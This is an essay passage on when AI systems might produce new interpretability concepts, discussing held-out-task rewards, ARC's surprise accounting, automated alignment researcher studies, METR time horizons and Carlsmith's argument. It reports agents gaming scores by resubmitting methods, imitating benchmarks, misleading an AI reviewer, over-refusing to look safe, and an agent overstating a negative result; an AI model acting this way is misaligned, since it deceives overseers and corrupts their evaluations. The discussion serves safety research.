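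A person who reads 300 randomly chosen explanations and finds no errors can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 100 are wrong, whether the batch contains 30,000 or 3 million. The experts in the study by Bai and colleagues needed an average of 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, 300 explanations would take 660 hours, or about four months of one person's work. But the calculation covers only errors that the reader would recognise. A reader who wrongly believes that a certain pattern can mean only one thing, as everyone did about the neuron for cats and cars, will miss the errors that follow from that belief, however many explanations they read.

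## Whether a measurable score can replace a new concept

A score that measured only how useful an explanation is would not depend on what its readers already believe. It would also spare people much of the reviewing, which the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes as the bottleneck since 2025. AI systems could try thousands of ways to describe a network and keep the highest-scoring ones. Some of these might use units and relations that no person had proposed.

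This is the most serious objection to the late-concepts premise. If the objection is right, people only have to supply the score, and AI systems can find the concepts by searching.

### A reward for help with unseen tasks

The forum post *Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) sets out a three-step design for such a search. Its author assumes AI systems that match research scientists at leading AI companies on well-defined tasks that take about a month. The argument is therefore about stronger systems than the agents of 2025, and the author forecasts that interpretability will be automated sometime between 2027 and 2030.

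1. A research agent develops a method, I, for analysing networks, using a set of practice tasks.
2. The method processes the target model M once, and the program stores the result, v. Training an SAE is a comparable step. The method doesn't know which questions will follow, so v has to be useful in general.
3. A second agent, the execution agent, works on tasks about M that the research agent has never seen, once with v and once without it. The research agent's reward depends on how much v helped.

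The post writes the reward as

R = Eₜ[ Rₜ( Eₓ[ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

where E stands for an average. For each task t, the method uses v to produce answers for the task's inputs x. Rₜ turns the average result into a score for that task, and R is the average over all tasks. In the post's outline of the program, Rₜ depends on the gain in accuracy and the saving in computing power, with a penalty proportional to the computing power used. A simple version would be

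Rₜ = (a₁ − a₀) + w · (c₀ − c₁)

where a is accuracy, c is computing power, 0 means without v and 1 means with it. The weight w sets how much a saving is worth. The one-off cost of producing v doesn't count.

One of the author's example tasks is to estimate how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt. Finding the true answer requires a search through prompts that takes a lot of computing power, but researchers need to run it only once and can then score any number of methods against it. Suppose that without v the execution agent's estimate is 10 percentage points off and takes 1,000 units of computing power. With method A it is 4 points off and takes 200 units, so A gains 6 points and saves 800 units. With method B the agent guesses immediately and is 12 points off, so B loses 2 points but saves almost all 1,000 units. If w is 0.005, A scores 6 + 4 = 10 and B scores −2 + 5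 = 3. If w is 0.05, A scores 46 and B scores 48, so the search ends up selecting the method that guesses.

Accuracy alone would not work as a reward, because an agent with enough computing power could solve most of these tasks just by running the model many times. But the author admits that the penalty for using computing power may need precise tuning, and that if tuning it by experiment takes too many resources, as it may, theoretical progress might be necessary after all.

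The unseen tasks are meant to rule out narrow tricks. A linear probe, a simple detector trained to read one property from the activations, might help with one task but would usually be useless for the next. The author thinks that about 25 tasks would be enough for practice, selection and a final test. People would not have to choose them perfectly, since a task that interpretability can't help with only slows the search.

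This goes beyond routine analysis, because the reward doesn't fix the possible answers in advance. The stored result could be a list of directions, a set of curves, a division of the parameters or something nobody has described. People still write the tasks and the reward, so they still do the conceptual work of deciding what makes an explanation good, but they no longer choose the ontology.

A reader's comment on the post points out that the method both describes the model and answers the questions in the formula, whereas in the outline of the program a separate execution agent answers them and doesn't improve from one round to the next. A description can therefore score well only if this agent can use it. The agent receives the method along with v, which may help, but a good description in unfamiliar terms could still score lower than a mediocre one in familiar terms.

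### Better scores without readable concepts

The author gives rough probabilities for what the search would have found when progress first levels off for a year.

| Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5% | A full translation of the network into an understandable program, whose units correspond to concepts people use |
| 35% | New structures that generalise circuits and features and recover much of the network's performance |
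| 25% | A collection of task-specific tools with no common level of description, which gives human researchers no systematic insight |
| 15% | Better ways of optimising inputs and outputs, which beat interpretability on every reward |
| 20% | Something else |

These are one person's guesses, but they are informative because their author is optimistic about automation. Only the first two outcomes, with a combined probability of 40 per cent, include anything like a new ontology. The next two also add up to 40 per cent, and in both the score rises without anyone gaining a concept. This can happen because the reward is based on making accurate predictions with little compute, so an unreadable network that predicts well gets the same reward as an elegant theory. The author suggests that a penalty on description length might prevent those two outcomes.

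Even under the second outcome, the explained part of the network might perform only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That would still be an advance, because Bushnaq estimates that the best SAEs of 2024 left a larger gap than this. People could study the new structures and build on them, but the author thinks this might take more than a year and leaves it out of the argument.

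Whether a method that people can't follow would refute the late-concepts premise depends on what a concept is for. Under Sharkey and colleagues' practical definition of understanding, such a method would count as understanding if it worked on new tasks, and people would not need to supply concepts early or late. But if people have to decide whether to trust a model and want reasons they can examine, a high score on 25 tasks would give them only evidence of past success, not those reasons.

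### Goals that nobody can score yet

The author limits the argument to problems with well-specified objectives, which excludes corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Researchers studying corrigibility still have to turn a vague idea into a precise one, and anyone who could write down the metric would already have done most of the research. The author says the same about power-seeking.

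The limit also applies within interpretability. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a model is failing a test on purpose. A method that learned to estimate a model's best possible performance has probably found structures that bear on this question, so the author expects it to transfer. But the team might also want to know whether the model is pursuing a secret long-term goal that plays out over ten times more text than any input in the search. Nothing in the reward would have favoured a description that includes such a goal.

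For the main search, the author rejects the obvious remedy of scoring the model's behaviour by how suspicious it looks to an AI judge. A strong search would learn the judge's biases instead of facts about the network. This is a version of the problem of errors that reviewers miss, and it gets worse as the search gets stronger.

### ARC's attempt to define a good explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a score that doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes to measure, in bits, how surprising a network's behaviour remains once somebody has explained it:

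total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts everything the explanation has to assume, so it is huge for an explanation that just lists every case. The second measures how improbable the behaviour would still be if we knew only the explanation, so it is huge for an empty one.

ARC's worked example is a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The same inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final OR gate joins the two. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

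| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, so after the first observation each TRUE carries log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise. The total for 256 of them is 106.25 bits. The last explanation removes all the remaining surprise because it shows that the bottom half is the negation of the top half, so one of the two must always be true.

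The third row shows a risk of replacing concepts with search. The pattern of NOT gates is half of the right answer, but it lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A search that keeps only clear improvements would probably discard it, while a person who suspects a hidden symmetry will keep looking. New concepts may often take almost as many bits to describe as they save until someone finds the next piece.

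ARC has since adopted a more concrete goal, which is to find explanations that let an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a rare catastrophe that occurs only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. A researcher who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from about a million inputs and multiply the results.

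An explanation could meet this standard by containing the answer. ARC prevents this by testing the explanation on many randomly chosen versions of the question, which is similar to the forum post's use of held-out tasks. The two approaches also agree about readability. ARC expects that an explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, since it intends an algorithm to read the explanation.

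The theory is still far from a score that agents could use on a language model. In a personal account from 2026, a researcher at ARC reports an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks, on average over random parameters. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the parameters, and the researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using such structure. ARC also has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its term for the kind of estimate it wants. So the people closest to a general score for explanations are doing slow conceptual work on what an explanation is.

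### Agents that search for training methods

Alignment researchers have already tried scored search on other problems. Anthropic announced one such experiment in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents outperformed human researchers.

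A larger study from the Anthropic Fellows Program followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The ten were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

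For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey written by other agents. Each agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and shared the scores with all five agents. The agents knew which benchmarks would be used but never saw the test questions, and they weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model.

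The score for a benchmark b is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, its score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 43 per cent. If it makes no progress on the third, its score is zero, however well it does on the others.

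According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had no information about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing usually beat the untrained model in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

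#### What the score missed

The variety of benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents worked against a single prompt injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. The method did not generalise to two other prompt injection benchmarks, where it widened the gap by 12 per cent on one and closed 2 per cent of it on the other. Three teams that each worked against one jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. These results support the forum post's requirement for many different tasks.

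Using several benchmarks together still had limits. On Petri's deception rating, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The extra work that separated the winner from the middle method produced no measurable gain in safety. This evidence is only suggestive, because Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested just four methods for each of two behaviours.

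In another experiment, agents worked on ten safety measures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring submission got 48, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission they accepted got 22. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusal. The researchers caught the problem because they had included a check for it from the start, knowing that refusing is the easiest way to look safe. A score for ontologies would need a similar check, but nobody yet knows the easiest way to make a poor ontology look good.

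The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden step. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions in that reasoning.

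The study's wording became more cautious between versions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version drops "reliably" from the title, adds "well-characterized", and attributes the decision to evaluations specified in advance. The last change is more accurate because fallible humans chose the evaluations. The later version also describes general capability as "largely" preserved. Scores for following instructions had fallen in all ten main runs, and the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

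### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers also collected 30 proposals from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap over several runs, while all the human proposals together averaged 20 per cent. When Anthropic compares only the best method from each side, it puts the agents' advantage at only 20 per cent. Those two methods share a central idea, which is to train the model to answer under pressure as it does without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples.

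The rules were also very different. The agents tried about 150 methods for each behaviour and saw a score after every attempt, while the people submitted one design and never saw its score. A design scored zero if it failed on even one benchmark or damaged general capability. No human proposal scored above zero on three of the seven behaviours, though some may have needed only a small correction that anyone would have made after a first test. The agents' best results were also partly luck, because each was picked from about 150 noisy scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that this isn't a direct comparison. The results do show that trying many methods works well when each attempt is cheap, and an agent cost about $4 an hour while a researcher cost $150.

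A second experiment looks more damaging to the strategy. The researchers started each of 30 new runs from a human proposal and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas produced more variety at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods as the agents settled on the same family of techniques.

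Human ideas may still be valuable even if experienced people can't improve the search by suggesting where to start. The agents without a human proposal had read the same survey of human research, so the experiment tested the value of adding one more human idea to the many they already had. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique.

### Where the concepts came from

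One set of runs on sycophancy shows how much a missing tool can limit results. The researchers restricted some agents to training the model on example answers, but let them write any examples they liked. These agents proposed more methods than any other group but closed only 4.5 per cent of the gap. Agents that could also have the model learn from a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7 per cent, and agents without restrictions closed 26.4 per cent.

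Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute the last difference mainly to activation steering. The unrestricted agents pushed the frozen copy's activations away from a "sycophantic" direction, which made it a better teacher. This kind of steering assumes that a feature is a direction, an idea interpretability researchers had supplied long before the agents used it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact sizes mean little. Still, more searching did not make up for the missing tools, as we would expect if some progress needs new concepts (premise 1).

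There is also evidence that a score can push agents toward novelty. In two runs, the researchers accepted only proposals that another AI model rated as surprising. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. So the agents' habit of following the literature was partly a choice, and they could depart from it when their proposals were selected for novelty. In Petri audits, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one for power seeking and worse for sycophancy. But these scores rate the novelty of a training method, and a method can reach the sixties by combining known ingredients in an unexpected way. Replacing directions with a different ontology would be a much bigger departure.

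Post-training against a benchmark also differs from forming an ontology because the benchmark relies on distinctions people have already made. The agents had to produce a model that lied less on the test, and nobody had to know why it did. MASK, the deception benchmark, could measure this because people had already separated lying from being wrong. A model lies if, under pressure, it contradicts what it says it believes when it isn't under pressure. Without that distinction, a benchmark might have counted every false statement as a lie, and agents could have raised the score by teaching the model more facts. An ontology for neural networks has to supply distinctions of this kind, so agents can't discover them by optimizing a score that already depends on them.

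The held-out-task reward avoids part of this difficulty by judging an ontology only by its uses, but the forum post proposes the design without testing it. Researchers could test it directly by giving the reward to agents whose training data ended before anyone had applied sparse autoencoders to language models, then checking whether the agents arrived at anything like a dictionary of directions. Success with current models would be hard to interpret because they may remember the published answer, as Claude did with the indirect object circuit.

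## When AI systems might produce new interpretability concepts

Testing agents that had never read about sparse autoencoders would give the most direct evidence of when AI can supply new concepts. Without such a test, estimates have to rely on how fast AI systems are improving at long tasks and how well they do at open-ended research. The premise that AI will supply new concepts late also needs a date for comparison.

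### Late compared with what

The premise compares when AI will produce new concepts with when it will do routine analysis. A gap between those dates does not by itself give human researchers a reason to change what they do. Suppose that agents can trace circuits reliably in 2027 and propose a good ontology in 2029. If nobody needs the ontology before 2035, AI will supply it in time. If people working without AI would not have found it until 2032, they would have spent years on something AI would produce sooner.

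Two other comparisons do bear on the strategy.

- **When people need the understanding.** AI is late if its concepts arrive after people have had to make the decisions that depend on them, such as whether to release a model that could do serious damage.
- **When people would get there unaided.** AI is late if human researchers would have found the same concepts sooner.

Human conceptual work matters most if people would finish before a concept is needed and AI would finish after. For example, people might need an ontology in 2028 and be able to find it in 2027, while AI wouldn't propose it until 2029. If AI could propose it by early 2028, human work would produce it a few months sooner. If people couldn't find it before 2031, both would be too late, and the case for human work would depend on how useful a partial result is.

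The pace of unaided human work is hard to estimate, since few researchers now work without AI, but the field's recent history gives a rough estimate of one notable conceptual step every year or two. Researchers described superposition in 2020, applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, identified absorption in 2024 and began to decompose parameters soon afterwards. None of these steps has settled what a network's units are.

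### From a time horizon to a date

The forum post on the held-out-task reward forecasts the development of new paradigms between 2027 and 2030. Its author started from the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, records how often an AI system completes each one, and fits a curve to the results. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the AI system succeeds half the time.

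The forum post's author guessed that a new paradigm would need a horizon of between 40 and 1,000 hours, or from one working week to about half a year. With a doubling time of 100 to 250 days, this led to the forecast interval, to which the author gave a 66 per cent chance. A simple formula brings the forecast up to date:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining, which is 1.32 from 16 hours to 40 hours and 5.97 from 16 hours to 1,000 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart shows a doubling about every four months, or 120 days.

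| Current horizon | Success rate | Wait for 40 hours | Wait for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% | 160 days | 720 days |
| 4 hours | 80% | 400 days | 960 days |
| 3.1 hours | 80% | 440 days | 1,000 days |

The first two rows use values for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the model's 80 per cent horizon at about four hours. The last row uses a somewhat lower value, which makes little difference. If we count from May 2026, AI systems would reach the target between October 2026 and April 2028 at 50 per cent success, and between mid-2027 and early 2029 at 80 per cent.

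The earliest of these dates has already passed. The idea that most neurons are clean, which drew attention to interpretability that month, came from Cammarata, not an agent. This doesn't refute the forecast, because 40 hours was only the optimistic end of a wide range. At the other end, with a doubling time of 250 days, reaching 1,000 hours would take almost 1,500 days, until June 2030. Newer data have made the early end of the forecast earlier and left the late end about where it was.

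### How far to trust the horizon

The 16 hours are a lower bound. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks are eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), which explains the warning. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, every wait in the first row is 120 days shorter. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

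Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, which in the formula is 1.2 doublings, or about 144 days.

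The formula also assumes that every doubling of task length is equally hard. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly get harder for AI systems as they get longer, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A trend line that includes these short tasks may overstate how fast AI will progress on longer ones. Above 30 minutes, the relation between length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumed, but nobody has the data to say whether it continues to 1,000 hours.

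A larger doubt is whether METR's time horizons apply to forming concepts. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that a program can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for forming concepts is a hundredth of the one for software, it was about ten minutes in May 2026, and each wait in the first row grows by 800 days.

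It isn't clear that forming a concept has a definite length. Cammarata took either about five seconds or thousands of hours to see the V shape, depending on when timing begins. METR measures a task's length by timing people who complete it with little prior context, much like new employees. But nobody can time a discovery before it is made, and the people who make discoveries in interpretability usually know their networks very well.

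### Horizons on real research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at research tasks their staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

A rough calculation from these figures treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours and assumes, as METR does, that the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time task length doubles. This puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. At that pace, agents would reach 40 hours after another 640 days, in mid-2028, and 1,000 hours after 1,350 days, in mid-2030. These dates fall within the original forecast, towards its later end, even though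 they come from a very different set of tasks.

At 80 per cent success, the same curves give much shorter time horizons of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear and unsolvable tasks, and nine minutes for Google. He argues that this horizon is growing far more slowly than the forecasts assume. At the growth rate of the rough curves, it would take more than eleven years to reach 40 hours. Two data points can't support a projection that long, but they do show that the results depend heavily on the success rate chosen.

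The success rate to require of an agent depends on how easily people can recognise a success. Suppose that an agent produces a good new ontology in one attempt out of 20. If a program could identify good ontologies, 60 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and an agent with a time horizon far below 40 hours might be enough. If people had to review every attempt, at the 2.2 hours that experts needed to review an interpretability project, they would spend 132 hours on mostly worthless proposals. They would also have to recognise that an unfamiliar idea was good. Agents therefore need to be much more reliable when the value of their concepts is hard to check, and the 80 per cent figures are the better guide in those cases.

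The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of the time at launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69 per cent for communication and 58 per cent for analysis. It also reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments, both of which a researcher needs to form a new concept.

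### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the best available test of open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agents tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the original researchers then graded the results as conference reviewers. The agents could not have memorised the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

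Both questions were about the internals of neural networks. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about building a detector that warns when a tabular-data model receives inputs unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had a $3,000 budget for model use, separate GPU credit, and six days, including a 24-hour extension.

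The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems began when experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, based on small tests. It had 110 hours left but never tried a new approach, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed signals.

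The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A later test against a rival method overturned its main claim. In his review, David Africa pointed out that working with the model's parameters had no advantage over working with its activations once the comparison was fair. Choosing between parameters and activations is a small instance of choosing between ontologies, and the agent did so before it had grounds to prefer either.

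Other AI systems reviewed the drafts fairly well, raising many of the objections that the graders later raised. Over about 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that each time one agent discarded a hypothesis, its next one was less interesting.

Some concepts, such as backup name movers and feature absorption, came from unexpected results. An agent that responds to such a result by adding a caveat will write an accurate report but miss the concept. The agents also had an easier job than conceptual researchers do, because someone had already chosen a question worth asking.

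#### Reasons for caution

Two questions is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The rules required a paper, so an agent that found nothing still had to write one. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into their first interpretation.

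To address an obvious objection, they repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent failed in much the same way, although it found real data for its tests, while the first agent had relied mainly on artificial changes. It also used its whole budget in just over two days, whereas the other agents had left more than half of theirs unused.

Some of these faults seem fixable with training, such as the poor sense of time and the neglect of instructions given days earlier. Training an agent to abandon a failing idea at the right moment will be harder, because it requires many long projects and a reliable assessment of each. The experiment also could not include Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI research.

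METR's November update includes two more tests of judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing an evaluation comes close to conceptual work, because a new evaluation can change what counts as evidence. In the other test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff may have set a high bar for their own speciality. Still, the results are consistent with the rejections by Africa and Nguyen, even though the tasks and graders were different.

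### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, up to the end of October 2026. Its main estimate is that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR attributes most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI, with a share of about 80 per cent that it calls very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

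If progress in general had doubled in speed, the horizon's doubling time might fall from 120 days to 60, and the waits in the first row of the table might fall to between 80 and 360 days. But the estimate is based on an index of tasks that are easy to verify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found faster progress on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up on work whose answers are harder to check.

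For the late-concepts premise, how Anthropic's researchers use AI matters more than how much it speeds up their work. They told METR that AI contributes to research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. A lab could double its pace with AI assistance while people still supplied every new concept. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these estimates little weight because they came from informal polls.

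Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

### What a proof can show

The strongest evidence that AI might produce new concepts early comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first version was 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000.

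Mathematicians have often expected a proof of this conjecture to need new ideas. If the report is right, AI systems can take part in research at the highest level, and it would be odd to assume that they can't form concepts. However, one newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, which also depends heavily on how Claude and Alpoge divided the work.

Lean verifies that the conclusion follows from the definitions. People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis, but that takes much less work than checking the proof. Lean does not assess whether any step contains an idea that mathematicians can use elsewhere. The drop from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 might come from a few powerful new definitions that replaced long stretches of case-by-case work, which most people would call concept formation. It might also come from removing repetition.

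A mathematician searching for a proof starts with a fixed statement and knows exactly what would count as proving it, so an AI system can fail a million times and keep the one success. Interpretability has no equivalent of that fixed statement. A researcher who proposes a new unit for describing networks also has to argue that it is the right kind of unit. The proof therefore supports the case for using AI to search where candidates can be scored. It is weaker evidence that AI can choose the standard for judging them, which is the part of interpretability's conceptual work that ARC is still struggling with.

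### Whether automated experiments lead to automated concepts

Even if AI takes on experiments before conceptual work, the experiments might soon lead to new concepts. Joe Carlsmith makes the most careful argument for this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they can rely on experiments and mathematics. They can evaluate the third kind, conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples of conceptual research are philosophy and forecasts about the far future.

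On this definition, Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. It was highly conceptual by the earlier test, which asks whether a result changes the possible answers. The two definitions also disagree about some interpretability research. Superposition and absorption introduced new answers, but researchers could test both on real networks, and Carlsmith counts circuit tracing as empirical work. The strategy may therefore reserve for people some work that he expects AI to do fairly early. Standards of explanation, such as how complete a circuit must be, are conceptual on either definition.

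He argues that empirical alignment research should be comparatively easy to automate, because experiments correct mistakes, and experiments on AI models run at the speed of computers. He then argues that once this research is automated, AI systems could do an enormous amount of empirical work on how to evaluate conceptual research, and people could then train and trust AI systems to do conceptual research too.

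Carlsmith describes several experiments of this kind. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could ask models trained only on older data to forecast events that have since happened. An interpretability version of the planted-mistake experiment might give readers ten arguments for a new unit of description, plant a flaw in half of them, and measure how often readers with AI assistance pick out the flawed ones.

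#### The judgement inside experiments

The argument is vulnerable at its first step. To do empirical research as well as the best people, an AI system has to decide which experiment is worth running, what a surprising result means and when to give up on an idea. Carlsmith lists creativity and research taste among the skills that normal science needs. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had plenty of experimental feedback and could run experiments without help, but they failed at these decisions. If conceptual judgement is already part of empirical work, automating the experiments doesn't automate the research, and the large volume of top-level empirical work that the argument predicts won't arrive before AI systems can produce new concepts.

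Carlsmith's possible answer is that experiments also provide a signal for training judgement. An agent that gives up too early will do worse than one that doesn't, and training over many projects could correct the habit. The AI reviewers' sensible objections suggest that part of such a signal already exists. But as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

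Interpretability raises a further difficulty because it is one of the tools Carlsmith wants to improve. He hopes that people could trust AI work they can't evaluate directly if they could see from the model's internals that it was trying to do good work. If the field lacks the concepts needed to see this, automated experiments will improve interpretability only slowly until somebody supplies those concepts. This weakens his argument but doesn't defeat it, because his other tools, such as debates between AI systems, don't depend on interpretability. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can automate alignment research without major conceptual advances that can't be tested, but he allows that such advances may be necessary.

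### When people will need the understanding

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research have moved closer. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to METR's findings at Anthropic, Zvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Naam thinks such forecasts rest on charts that exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

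If people need a much better understanding of neural networks by the end of 2027, AI could well produce new concepts too late. Some of the estimates based on METR's tasks fall before that date and some after, while those based on OpenAI's internal tasks fall after it. Human researchers would have little more than a year, which is enough for about one conceptual step at the field's past pace.

These dates are linked, though. People need the understanding urgently because AI systems are becoming able to do research, and the same ability might supply the concepts. Both dates would come sooner if AI progressed faster than expected and later if it stalled. A planner should therefore care less about either date than about the time between AI becoming able to speed up its own development and becoming able to form good concepts about neural networks.

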